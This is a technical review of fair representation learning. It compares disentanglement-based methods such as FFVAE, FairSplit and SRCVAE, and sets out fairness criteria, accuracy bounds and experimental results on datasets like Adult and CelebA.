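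Some human characteristics violate even the weaker assumption. For instance, only people with a prostate can develop prostate cancer, so some combinations of sex and diagnosis are impossible. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes correlated factors, which can still vary separately, from factors linked by an exact rule, such as age and year of birth in a survey taken on a single day. When factors are linked by an exact rule, the data have fewer independent directions than named factors, so disentanglement scores designed for one direction per factor are misleading.

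### What it means to separate correlated factors

When s and y are correlated, a part of the code that holds only y still carries information about s. Even with labels for every factor, a developer therefore has to decide what a separate part should contain. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of a banana, where a part of the code that records only the shape also suggests that the fruit is yellow.

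Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, derive the best linear code under several constraints and prove that stricter ones weaken the match between each dimension and its own variable. We can apply their formulas to two variables with a correlation of 0.8 that the original code records perfectly:

| Constraint on the code | Correlation of the y-dimension with y | Correlation of the y-dimension with s |
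|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The two dimensions must be uncorrelated | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Each dimension must be uncorrelated with the other variable | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The second row matters for unsupervised methods because most of them push the dimensions towards independence. Deleting the s-dimension of such a code would leave a y-dimension that still has a correlation of 0.45 with s and is a worse measure of y than before. Making the y-dimension uncorrelated with s would make it a much worse measure still.

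Almudévar and Ortega propose a different condition. The part of the code for y should tell us nothing more about the other factors once we know y:

p(r_y | y, s) = p(r_y | y)

The banana's shape satisfies this, because it is correlated with yellow only through the kind of fruit. If the condition holds and the predictor uses only r_y, then P(ŷ = 1 | y, s) = P(ŷ = 1 | y), which is equalized odds. When the factors are correlated, this kind of disentanglement therefore gives equal error rates but not equal rates of positive predictions.

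Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, compare the two kinds of independence in a linear example. Two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, and a noisy measurement of each is available. They calculate how much of the attributes' variance the best estimates explain, first with that correlation and then after it disappears:

| Requirement during training | Correlation of 0.8 | No correlation |
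|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also independence between the two parts | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also independence once either attribute is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When accuracy is the only aim, the estimate of one attribute gives its own measurement a weight of 0.81 and the other attribute's measurement 0.14. The second measurement helps compensate for noise in the first, but only while the attributes stay correlated. In a fairness setting, the estimate of the target y would partly depend on the sensitive variable s, even though the developer had labels for both. Enforcing conditional independence prevents this and lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while full independence lowers it by 22.

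Funke and colleagues enforce conditional independence with an adversarial method that uses attribute labels, and report that it also helps when labels are incomplete. But even complete labels may be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers correlations that remain among observations with the same label. For example, motion sensor data might be labeled "walking" for both slow and fast walkers. If older people more often walk slowly, a code that records walking speed still depends on age once the label is known. The paper therefore searches for such subtypes and requires independence within each of them.

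### The gap that remains with a perfectly separated code

Suppose an encoder has solved the first problem. Groups A and B are equal in size, and y is positive for 70% of A and 30% of B. One part of the code gives s exactly. The other part indicates y with a 35% error rate, which is the same for both groups and both outcomes.

A predictor trained on both parts combines them. For someone in group A, the probability that y = 1 is 81% if the y-part is positive and still 56% if it is negative, because positive outcomes are so common in the group. With a threshold of 50%, the predictor accepts everyone in group A, and by the same calculation it rejects everyone in group B. It therefore outputs s, with an accuracy of 70% and a demographic parity gap of 100 points, even though the code separates y from s perfectly.

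If a developer removes the s-part, the predictor has to follow the y-part. Accuracy falls to 65%, and the positive rates become 56% in group A and 44% in group B, a gap of 12 points. The predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly, because in both groups it accepts 65% of people with y = 1 and 35% of people with y = 0.

The result depends on how accurate the y-part is:

| Error rate of the y-part | Accuracy and gap with both parts | Accuracy and gap without the s-part |
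|---|---|---|
| 35% | 70%, 100 points | 65%, 12 points |
| 20% | 80%, 24 points | 80%, 24 points |
| 5% | 95%, 36 points | 95%, 36 points |
| 0% | 100%, 40 points | 100%, 40 points |

When the y-part is wrong less than 30% of the time, its evidence outweighs the difference in base rates, so the prediction does not depend on s even without any intervention. Removing the s-part matters most when the rest of the code contains little information about y.

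The last column also shows that the parity gap grows as predictions improve. For any predictor that satisfies equalized odds,

demographic parity gap = base-rate gap × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

With a 35% error rate, the gap is 0.40 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.12. Only an uninformative predictor would have no gap, so deleting the sensitive part of a perfectly separated code cannot produce demographic parity. To get parity from an informative predictor, a developer would have to let predictions depend on s in a way that offsets the difference in base rates.

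Choosing the most accurate predictor can make predictions less fair here, although it usually made them fairer in the 2019 study. With a 35% error rate, the most accurate predictor is the one that outputs s. Among predictors without the s-part, the most accurate one has the largest parity gap.

Removing s can still improve accuracy if the groups' base rates later change. If both rates became 50%, the predictor that outputs s would be right only half the time. The predictor that uses the y-part would still be right for 65% of people, and its parity gap would fall to zero.

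### The bound on accuracy when base rates differ

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that applies to every code and every predictor:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive outcomes by at most the group's error rate. If the outcomes differ by 40 points between groups and the predictions by only 10, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 points.

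In the worked example, exact parity requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 40%. The groups are equal in size, so overall accuracy can't exceed 80%. A predictor that knew both y and s could reach this limit by accepting half of each group. It would then reject 20 of every 100 people in group A who have y = 1 and accept 20 of every 100 in group B who have y = 0. Alternatively, it could make no mistakes in group A and accept an extra 40 of every 100 people in group B, which gives the same total but puts all the errors in group B.

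Overall accuracy can hide this outcome. If group B made up 10% of the population, the second solution would have an overall error rate of 4%, even though 40% of the predictions for group B would be wrong. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives both groups equal weight for this reason.

They also trained neural networks on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, a base-rate gap of 19.7 points. A second network tried to infer sex from the first network's internal code, and the first received a penalty when this succeeded:

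| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and increased the overall error by less than one percentage point. This is consistent with the bound, which at that gap requires the two error rates to add up to at least 16.5%. They already added up to 27.5% without the penalty. The bound is most restrictive for accurate predictors, which have few errors to redistribute. The highest weight has a different drawback, since it added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points.

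### Demographic parity or equalized odds

The case for demographic parity is strongest when the recorded target is itself unfair. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom are reliable borrowers, but past decisions distorted the records. In group A, the records list all 50 reliable people as reliable, along with 20 who are not. In group B, they list only 30 of the 50 reliable people and nobody else. The recorded base rates are then 70% and 30%, as in the worked example.

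A predictor that perfectly reproduces these records satisfies equalized odds when measured against them. But it accepts every person in group A who is actually reliable and only 60% of those in group B. Parity would be a better aim here, because the true base rates are equal. We can't tell from the records alone that they are equal, because the records would look the same if the groups really differed.

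Parity is also easier to check because it requires only predictions and group labels, whereas equalized odds also requires the true outcomes. A bank may wait years to learn whether someone repays a loan, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

The main argument for equalized odds is that it allows a perfect predictor. If a disease really is more common in one group, a test that found every case and raised no false alarms would violate demographic parity. Enforcing parity would mean missing cases in one group or treating healthy people in the other. Parity also doesn't constrain who within each group receives the positive predictions. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in group A and picking the same share of group B at random.

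A drawback of equalized odds is that imperfect predictions can mean different things for different groups. In the worked example without the s-part, 81% of the people accepted from group A have y = 1, compared with 44% of those accepted from group B. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that when base rates differ, an imperfect yes-or-no predictor can't equalize both its error rates and how often each of its predictions is correct. A lender would therefore see a higher default rate among the borrowers it accepted from group B, and might later use this to justify treating the group more strictly.

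Equalized odds is the better aim if y measures what it should equally well in every group, as a biopsy result might. If y records earlier human decisions, such as who was arrested or promoted, equal error rates can preserve the bias in those decisions. Developers should then look for a better target first, and use parity if they have good reason to think the true base rates are similar. For the car insurer, recorded claims are more like a biopsy result than an arrest record, although groups may differ in how often they report minor accidents.

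Methods for learning fair codes have different aims. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) mainly targets demographic parity by excluding sensitive dimensions from prediction. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) matches the groups' codes separately for each value of y, which brings their error rates closer together and allows for differences in base rates. When s and y are correlated, a test that reports only the parity gap would penalize the second method for those differences, even if it had removed every other influence of s.

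## Removing the sensitive part when training data include labels for it

When the training data include labels for s, the training objective can assign s to a known part of the code, so the developer does not have to rely on the encoder to separate it from the other factors. The developer can then remove that part. The encoder takes only the observation x as input, so the finished system does not need s.

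### FFVAE: one dimension for each sensitive variable

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), designed for developers who can list several possibly sensitive variables but do not know which ones a later user will need to remove. The model splits its latent code into b, which has one dimension for each sensitive variable (b₁ for s₁, b₂ for s₂, and so on), and z, which holds everything else.

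Training aims to make each dimension of b predictive of its own sensitive variable, the dimensions of b independent of each other, and z independent of b. The dimensions of z may depend on each other, since nobody needs to remove one non-sensitive factor without another. This makes the goal less demanding than full disentanglement.

With k sensitive variables, each recorded as yes or no, training maximises

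E[log p(x | z, b)] + α · E[log p(s | b)] − γ · KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · q(b₁) · … · q(b_k)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

The first and last terms are the reconstruction term and the penalty of an ordinary VAE. The second term, with weight α, trains b to predict the labels. The model computes the probability that sⱼ = 1 from bⱼ alone, as 1/(1 + e^(−bⱼ)), so no other dimension contributes to that prediction. The third term, with weight γ, penalises total correlation but treats z as a single block. FFVAE estimates this term with a classifier, as FactorVAE does.

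Both weights are necessary. With α = 0, the method is essentially FactorVAE, which may separate the factors but does not control which dimension holds s. With γ = 0, b predicts s, but z may hold a second copy of s, which remains after the developer deletes b.

The effect of the weight γ also depends on α. Creager and colleagues trained FFVAE on images with correlated factors and measured the Mutual Information Gap on images with uncorrelated factors. Raising γ lowered the score when α was 200 or less, probably because training became unstable, but improved it when α was 300 or more. The best scores came when α was much larger than γ.

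### Removing several variables at once

To remove a sensitive variable, the user deletes its dimension of b or replaces it with random numbers. For a group defined by two variables, such as women over 60, the user removes both dimensions. The same encoder can therefore serve one team that has to remove sex and another that has to remove both sex and age.

Fairness across combinations of sensitive variables requires z to be independent of all the variables taken together, not just of each one. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, and one dimension of z is 1 whenever the two are equal. This dimension is independent of s₁ and of s₂ separately. But if a predictor outputs it, everyone with s₁ = s₂ = 1 gets a positive prediction, while only a third of other people do, a gap of 67 points even after the user has deleted all of b. FFVAE's third term penalises such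 a code because it compares the joint distribution of all the parts with the product of their separate distributions.

The second and third terms of the objective cannot both reach their best values when the sensitive variables are correlated with each other. If b₁ and b₂ determine s₁ and s₂ exactly, then b₁ and b₂ must be correlated too.

A similar conflict arises when s is correlated with y. If b determines s, then z can be independent of b only if it loses some information about y. FFVAE is therefore designed for demographic parity, not equalized odds.

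### How FFVAE performed

Creager and colleagues tested their encoders on data not used to train them. They froze each encoder, removed the dimensions for the chosen sensitive variables, and trained a neural network to predict a target whose labels the encoder had not seen. β-VAE and FactorVAE do not assign dimensions to sensitive variables, so for these models they removed the dimension most correlated with the chosen variable. For a combination of variables, they removed the two most correlated dimensions.

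The first test used DSpritesUnfair, a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. The encoder received labels for shape and size, and the target was whether the object was on the right. When size was the sensitive variable, every method gave accurate predictions with a small parity gap, because size is unrelated to position. When shape was the sensitive variable, FFVAE removed almost the whole gap and lost very little accuracy, while none of the alternatives reduced the gap by more than about 5 points. For combinations of shape and size, FFVAE almost always matched or beat the alternatives.

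Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that a predictor can bring its demographic parity gap near zero with little loss of accuracy only if the difference in base rates between groups is no larger than the errors it was already making. The result would therefore not hold if the sensitive attribute and the label were much more strongly correlated.

A larger α also made shape harder to predict from what remained of the code. It became harder than predicting shape from the five other true factors, which include position. This suggests the code had also lost some information about position, as parity requires.

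The Communities and Crime data set contains about 120 statistics for each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The sensitive variables were the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Black residents, and the percentage of residents who do not speak English well. The target was the rate of violent crime. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but it did not achieve the best balance of accuracy and parity for every combination of sensitive variables. These variables are correlated, so the data set involves the conflict described above. Because each row describes a neighbourhood, parity here means equal predictions for different kinds of neighbourhood, which does not necessarily mean equal treatment of the people in them.

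The hardest test used CelebA, with labels for "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male" as the sensitive variables and heavy make-up as the target. Creager and colleagues examined the three variables singly and in twelve combinations of two. FFVAE was more accurate than β-VAE at every level of parity for men without glasses. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE produced no solution with a small parity gap. Neither method performed well across all the subgroups.

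The CelebA results also depended on drawing a fresh random code from an image's cloud each time the researchers used the image to train the predictor. Predictors trained on the means were more accurate but had a much worse parity gap. One likely reason is that, as with FactorVAE, a penalty on drawn codes can leave the means strongly dependent. Random draws also blur weak traces of s in z. A developer who passes the means to the predictor, as is usual, could therefore lose much of the protection.

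### Deleting the sensitive part or covering it with noise

If a developer trains a new predictor on the modified representation, deleting the sensitive part should give nearly the same result as replacing it with independent noise, because the predictor learns to ignore the noise. An existing predictor can't run after deletion because its input is the wrong length. It can run with noise, but it uses the random numbers as if they were real values of the sensitive part.

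In the earlier example where the y-part has a 35% error rate, the predictor trained on both parts outputs s. If the developer replaces the s-part with a coin toss and does not retrain, the predictor outputs the coin toss. The gap falls to zero, but accuracy is 50%, compared with 65% after retraining on the y-part.

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker form of noise. It attaches two small trainable modules to a frozen image model, one for the target and one for the sensitive variable. It limits the length of the sensitive part to a fixed value, adds Gaussian noise to it, and passes both parts to the predictor. Further penalties push the two parts towards being perpendicular, reduce the dependence between the task part and s, and reduce the parity gap directly.

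Tang and colleagues prove that replacing the sensitive part with independent noise makes the whole code independent of s if the task part already is. Their own method does not meet this condition, because the task part still carries some information about s, and because adding noise to the sensitive part does not replace it. To measure what was left, they trained classifiers to predict sex from different parts of the code. The target was whether a person in CelebA was smiling:

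| Input to the classifier | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|
| Sensitive part without noise | 99.0% |
| Task part alone | 68.3% |
| Both parts, one draw of noise | 52.1% |
| Both parts, average of 5 draws | 63.6% |
| Both parts, average of 50 draws | 92.5% |

The figure of 52.1% understates the remaining information, because the noise only made the classifier harder to train. The combined code includes the task part, so a classifier that ignored the noisy numbers could still reach 68.3%. The last row shows a more serious weakness: anyone who can obtain repeated codes for the same photograph can recover the person's sex by averaging them, since averaging 50 draws divides the variance of the noise by 50. Deleting the sensitive part, instead of adding noise to it, prevents recovery by averaging.

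When Tang and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time, noise reduced the parity gap for predicting smiling from 12.3 to 9.1 points and slightly raised accuracy. For predicting a big nose, with age as the sensitive variable, noise reduced the gap from 27.2 to 22.9 points but increased the difference in true positive rates from 13.5 to 17.3 points. They did not test a version that deleted the sensitive part and kept the other penalties, so the results do not show that noise works better than deletion. Random noise can also give the same person different predictions on different occasions, which would be hard to defend in lending or insurance. Deletion is the better default when the developer can train a new predictor.

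### FairSplit: learning which dimensions to remove

FFVAE fixes the sensitive dimensions in advance, whereas FairSplit, which Shkabrii and colleagues published in October 2026, selects during training which dimensions to keep. It trains an encoder and a predictor of y together, and a mask assigns each dimension of the code to the kept part or the removed part. The predictor receives only the kept part. Unlike FFVAE, FairSplit is not a VAE and does not reconstruct x.

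The method first trains for a short time on prediction alone and then alternates between two steps:

1. It holds the mask fixed and updates the encoder and the predictor. The loss consists of the prediction error, an independence penalty, and two terms that pull the kept part towards the average for each class of y and the removed part towards the average for each sensitive group.
2. It holds the encoder fixed and recalculates the mask.

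The independence penalty uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures whether pairs of observations that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of distance, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. The penalty is

ρ_f · HSIC(kept part, s) − ρ_s · HSIC(removed part, s)

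The first term pushes information about s out of the kept part. The second term has a minus sign, so it rewards the encoder for storing that information in the removed part.

For the mask, let Vⱼ(y) be the variation in dimension j among people with the same value of y, measured as the sum of squared distances from their average. Let Vⱼ(s) be the same quantity among people in the same sensitive group. The mask value minimises m²·Vⱼ(y) + (1 − m)²·Vⱼ(s), which gives

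mⱼ = Vⱼ(s) / (Vⱼ(y) + Vⱼ(s))

FairSplit averages this value over recent batches and keeps the dimension if the average is above 0.5, which happens when y explains more of the dimension's variation than s does. If y explains 50% of the variation and s explains 40%, then Vⱼ(y) is proportional to 0.5 and Vⱼ(s) to 0.6, so mⱼ = 0.6/1.1 ≈ 0.55. FairSplit keeps this dimension even though it contains a good deal of information about s. The mask only selects dimensions, so the independence penalty has to remove the information about s from the ones it keeps.

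### The bound on the parity gap

Shkabrii and colleagues prove an upper limit on a version of the parity gap. It applies to predictors with a linear head, meaning that the last step multiplies the kept part of the code by a matrix of weights to get one score for each class. Let Δ be the largest distance between the average scores of any two groups. Then

Δ ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC(kept part, s)

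Here K is the number of classes, d is the number of kept dimensions, B is the largest absolute weight, and c depends on the group sizes. The bound uses a simple linear form of HSIC, which is the sum of the squared covariances between the code's dimensions and the group indicators.

The proof is short for two groups with shares p and 1 − p. Let δ be the difference between the groups' average codes.

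1. The linear HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖δ‖², so ‖δ‖ = √HSIC / (√2 · p(1 − p)).
2. The head multiplies codes by its weight matrix W, so the average scores differ by Wδ.
3. W has K · d relevant entries, none larger than B in absolute value, so the length of Wδ is at most B · √(K · d) · ‖δ‖.

The constant c is therefore 1/(√2 · p(1 − p)). It is 2.8 for groups of equal size and 14.9 if one group makes up 5% of people, so the guarantee is much weaker for small minorities. In the trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the true value of Δ on the Adult data and 14.3 times the true value on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending among US defendants in which the smallest of four groups makes up 5%.

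The bound applies to average scores, so it does not limit differences in the decisions based on those scores. Suppose 90% of group A have a score of 1 and 10% have a score of −9, while 90% of group B have a score of −1 and 10% have a score of 9. Both averages are 0, so Δ is 0. With a threshold at 0, the predictor accepts 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The Gaussian form of HSIC that FairSplit uses in training can detect such differences, but the theorem does not cover them.

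The guarantee also depends on the linear head. A non-linear predictor can use traces of s that a linear one cannot, and Shkabrii and colleagues found that a small neural network could still predict s from the kept part. Replacing the linear head with a non-linear one on CelebA raised the parity gap from 18.3 to 23.1 points, still far below the 53.7 points of a non-linear predictor without FairSplit.

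Keeping fewer dimensions was not enough to make predictions fair in their experiments, although the factor √d might suggest that it helps. When they switched off the independence penalty on the kept part, only 25 of the 512 dimensions remained on average, but the gap was 51.7 points.

### How much the separation contributes

An independence penalty can reduce the parity gap without splitting the code at all. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this on CelebA, with sex as the sensitive variable and the label "attractive" as the target. This label records the annotators' opinions, so demographic parity is a reasonable aim. The two groups' base rates differ by 40 points. Average precision, the accuracy measure below, is high when the predictor gives higher scores to positive cases than to negative ones:

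| Version | Parity gap | Average precision | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 points | 84.5 | 512 |
| Independence penalty on the whole code | 26.6 points | 80.7 | 512 |
| Mask added, no loss terms for the removed part | 22.2 points | 80.1 | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 points | 80.4 | 334 |

The gap fell by 34.5 points, 26.2 of them from the penalty on the whole code. Splitting the code contributed the other 8.3, with almost the same average precision. The pattern was similar on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with age group as the target and race as the sensitive variable. On UTKFace, the gap fell from 27.9 points to 17.8, then 15.3 and finally 12.6.

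Storing sensitive information separately therefore helps, but most of the improvement comes from labels for s and a direct penalty on dependence. The full method also had a smaller gap on CelebA than the seven other methods in the same comparison.

### Reusing the code for a new target

A stronger reason to split the code is that others can reuse the kept part. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this with three frozen image models: two versions of CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They used FairSplit to train a small network on top of each model to produce a code of 256 numbers, with high cheekbones as the target and sex as the sensitive variable. They then froze this network and the mask, and trained a new linear predictor, without labels for sex, to decide from the kept part whether a person was young.

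| Frozen model | Parity gap for "young", ordinary code | With FairSplit | Average precision, ordinary code | With FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 points | 9.1 points | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 points | 12.2 points | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 points | 9.1 points | 95.2 | 90.9 |

The gap fell by about half or more for every model. A developer could use labels for s once, delete them, and let other teams train predictors on the kept part. Those teams would not need sensitive data for training, but they would need some to check the result.

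The test is favourable because both targets are visible traits in the same collection of photographs and the new predictor was linear. A target that depends mainly on the removed dimensions would be harder to predict. The encoder also still computes the removed part, and anyone with access to the model can use that part to infer a person's sex. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore advise developers to protect the model's parameters if this information must stay private.

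### The cost when base rates differ

Removing s worsens prediction more when the groups differ more in y. To isolate this effect, Shkabrii and colleagues predicted smiling in CelebA photographs and resampled them to vary the gap in smiling rates between men and women. They kept the overall share of smiling people, the share of each sex, the sample size and all the training settings the same.

| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss of average precision |
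|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.9 |
| 15 points | 14.4 points | 6.6 points | 1.1 |
| 25 points | 24.7 points | 12.6 points | 2.3 |
| 35 points | 35.4 points | 17.4 points | 3.9 |
| 45 points | 45.7 points | 20.3 points | 6.7 |

With ordinary training, the parity gap almost equals the base-rate gap, because smiling is easy to predict. FairSplit roughly halved the parity gap in most rows, so it generally removed more points as the base-rate gap grew. The loss of average precision rose more than sevenfold. The bound on accuracy for groups with different base rates makes some loss unavoidable here.

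### Missing and incorrect labels

In practice, some people do not disclose s and some records are wrong. Shkabrii and colleagues simulated both problems on CelebA without adjusting FairSplit's settings. When a label was missing, they used the photograph only to learn the target:

| Labels for sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|
| All correct | 18.3 points |
| 10% missing | 21.8 points |
| 30% missing | 28.0 points |
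| 50% missing | 36.7 points |
| 70% missing | 46.5 points |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 points |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 points |
| No FairSplit | 52.8 points |

Having 10% of the labels wrong did as much damage as having 30% missing, and having 30% wrong removed the entire gain. Wrong labels make the penalty much weaker for the same dependence on s, which helps to explain these results. If each label is flipped with probability e, the covariance between the code and the recorded label is 1 − 2e times the true covariance. HSIC depends on the square of this factor, which is 0.64 for e = 10% and 0.16 for e = 30%. FairSplit uses a normalised form of HSIC, so the exact numbers may differ. Increasing the penalty's weight might recover part of the gain, but the experiment did not test this.

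Leaving a doubtful label blank is therefore safer than guessing it. If developers fill gaps in the records by inferring sex from first names, even a 10% error rate would undo a good part of the benefit. Results on real data could also be worse than in the simulation, because the simulation removed and flipped labels at random, while people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

### Other supervised designs

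Other methods differ mainly in how they keep s out of the part used for prediction. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) changes the prior of the VAE. It gives the target part and the sensitive part prior means that point in perpendicular directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and trains the target part so that a classifier can do no better than guess s from it. This training is essential because perpendicular prior means do not make the two parts independent. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces FarconVAE, which takes pairs of people with the same y but different s, pulls their non-sensitive parts together, and pushes their sensitive parts apart. It also swaps the non-sensitive parts within each pair and requires the decoder to rebuild both original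 observations. Because FarconVAE matches people on y, it is closer to equalized odds than to parity.

Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Adult data. A linear classifier predicted sex with 68.9% accuracy from Sarhan and colleagues' code and 67.4% from FarconVAE's. Oh and colleagues use 50% as the level of random guessing, but about 67.5% of the people in this data set are men, so always answering "male" would be about as accurate. By this test, both methods hid sex almost completely from the linear classifier, and the difference between them is small. In FarconVAE's equations, the encoder also takes s and y as inputs. In use, a separate classifier predicts y, and a system without s would need a similar substitute for s.

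*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) applies a mask to regions of a chest X-ray rather than to dimensions of a code. The mask selects the regions that best match text descriptions of diseases, while an adversarial term penalizes the encoder for storing race or gender. The method needs race and gender labels only during training. The adversarial term is important because signs of race or gender may be spread over the whole image, and then no choice of regions would exclude them.

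Rashid and colleagues tested whether the model could recognise X-rays with no abnormal findings. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset, its accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 77.2% for the same type of network without these additions. The ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate across racial groups rose from 0.77 to 0.87, where 1 means equal rates. The same ratio for accuracy fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. On CheXpert, a second dataset, the ratio of true positive rates across combinations of race and gender rose only from 0.43 to 0.47, so most of that disparity remained.

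## Finding the sensitive part when no labels for it exist

FFVAE and FairSplit can remove the sensitive part of a code because training with labels for s puts it in a known place. An encoder trained without labels may also give s its own dimension, but the dimensions are unnamed and in no particular order, so a developer needs another source of knowledge to find the one to delete. Researchers have tried using an expert's causal diagram, text that people wrote about themselves, and human judgement of what each part of a code responds to.

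### A causal diagram in place of labels

Grari and colleagues ask an expert to sort the recorded features into x_c, which s does not influence, and x_d, which it may influence. For the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive variable and income as the target, x_c contains race, age and native country, and x_d contains everything else, including education, occupation, marital status and working hours. Their method, SRCVAE (Sensitive Retrieval Causal Variational Autoencoder), then tries to recover whatever influenced x_d and y but is missing from x_c. If the expert sorted the features correctly, this includes s.

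The method has two stages, and the first three steps belong to the first stage:

1. An encoder reads x_c, x_d and y and produces a code z, the stand-in for s.
2. A decoder receives z and x_c and tries to rebuild x_d and y. It already has x_c, so z only needs to supply what x_c leaves out.
3. One penalty keeps the overall distribution of z close to a standard Gaussian, and another reduces any dependence between z and x_c.
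4. A separate predictor learns y from x_c and x_d, with a penalty if its output depends on z.

The two training losses are

encoder and decoder: −E[log p(x_d, y | x_c, z)] + λ_m · MMD(q(z), p(z)) + λ_i · HGR(x_c, z)

predictor: prediction error + λ · HGR(h(x), z)

where h(x) is the predictor's output. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions. HGR, the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, measures dependence:

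HGR(u, v) = the largest correlation between f(u) and g(v), over all functions f and g

The HGR coefficient is 0 if u and v are independent. Suppose u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and v = u². The ordinary correlation is 0, but HGR is 1 because f can square u. SRCVAE estimates the coefficient by training two neural networks as f and g.

For equalized odds, the predictor's penalty applies separately to people with y = 0 and people with y = 1. The trained predictor takes only the recorded features as input, so nobody has to compute z for a new customer.

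### How well the stand-in works

On the Adult data, the penalty in step 3 reduced the dependence between z and x_c from 81.7% to 22.6%. Grari and colleagues then plotted the codes in two dimensions and coloured them by sex, which they had withheld from training. The codes for men and women, which overlapped without the penalty, formed much clearer groups with it.

The predictor also became much fairer. The ratio of the lower to the higher rate of positive predictions rose from 29.5% without the predictor's penalty to 83.1% with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, and accuracy fell slightly. The small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the predictor remained useful, because a model that always predicts an income of $50,000 or less would be right about 75% of the time on this data set.

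Grari and colleagues compared SRCVAE with other methods that train without s. FairRF and ProxyFairness reduce the influence of recorded features that probably correlate with s, while FairBalance groups similar people and rebalances the data. They tested ARL, which tries to improve results for the worst-served groups, only on equalized odds. SRCVAE was more accurate than all of these methods at almost every level of fairness on both Adult and Default, a credit default data set. The difference in accuracy was larger on Default, where the recorded features are less obviously related to s. Training on the true s gave the best results throughout.

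The Adult dataset is a fairly easy test because its "relationship" column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so the data come close to recording sex. A file of insurance customers would contain much less information for building a stand-in for religion.

A developer who really lacked s would also struggle to choose λ. In another set of models on the Adult data, the ratio of positive rates rose from 70.4% at λ = 0.45 to 88.3% at λ = 0.50. Without s, the developer can see how strongly the predictions depend on z but cannot calculate this ratio.

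### What else ends up in the stand-in

The training objective does not single out sex, so the encoder stores in z whatever helps the decoder and is missing from x_c. Suppose the car insurer wants a stand-in for sex and has recorded age, first name, occupation and type of car. The expert puts age in x_c and the rest in x_d. Ethnic origin is not in the records, but it influences first names and, through unequal opportunities, occupations. Information about ethnic origin would help the decoder reconstruct first name and occupation, so the encoder stores it in z along with sex.

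Grari and colleagues give z several continuous dimensions to allow for such leaks. A single yes-or-no stand-in would have to represent both sex and ethnic origin with one value and might follow ethnic origin more closely, while several dimensions can hold both. Five dimensions on Adult and three on Default gave better accuracy than one at every level of parity.

They also prove that extra information in z does not weaken the protection. If s is one component of z, then

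HGR(ŷ, z) ≥ HGR(ŷ, s)

Any function of s is then also a function of z, so the maximum over functions of z is at least as large as the maximum over functions of s. Making predictions independent of z therefore makes them independent of s.

The theorem assumes that z contains s completely. If it only contains a noisy version, the guarantee fails. In the following invented example, the stand-in matches the true group for 80% of people:

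| True group | Stand-in | People | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 | 40 |
| A | B | 20 | 20 |
| B | A | 20 | 0 |
| B | B | 80 | 20 |

The predictor accepts 40 of the 100 people with each value of the stand-in, so its output is independent of the stand-in. But it accepts 60% of group A and only 20% of group B. A developer who saw only the stand-in would conclude that the predictions satisfied parity.

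Too much information in z causes a different problem. Ability, ambition and luck also affect education and income without being caused by race, age or native country, so they belong in z as much as sex does. If z captured everything in x_d that x_c cannot explain, a predictor independent of z could use little except x_c, which on Adult consists of race, age and native country. The penalty does not discourage the predictor from relying more on race as it relies less on sex.

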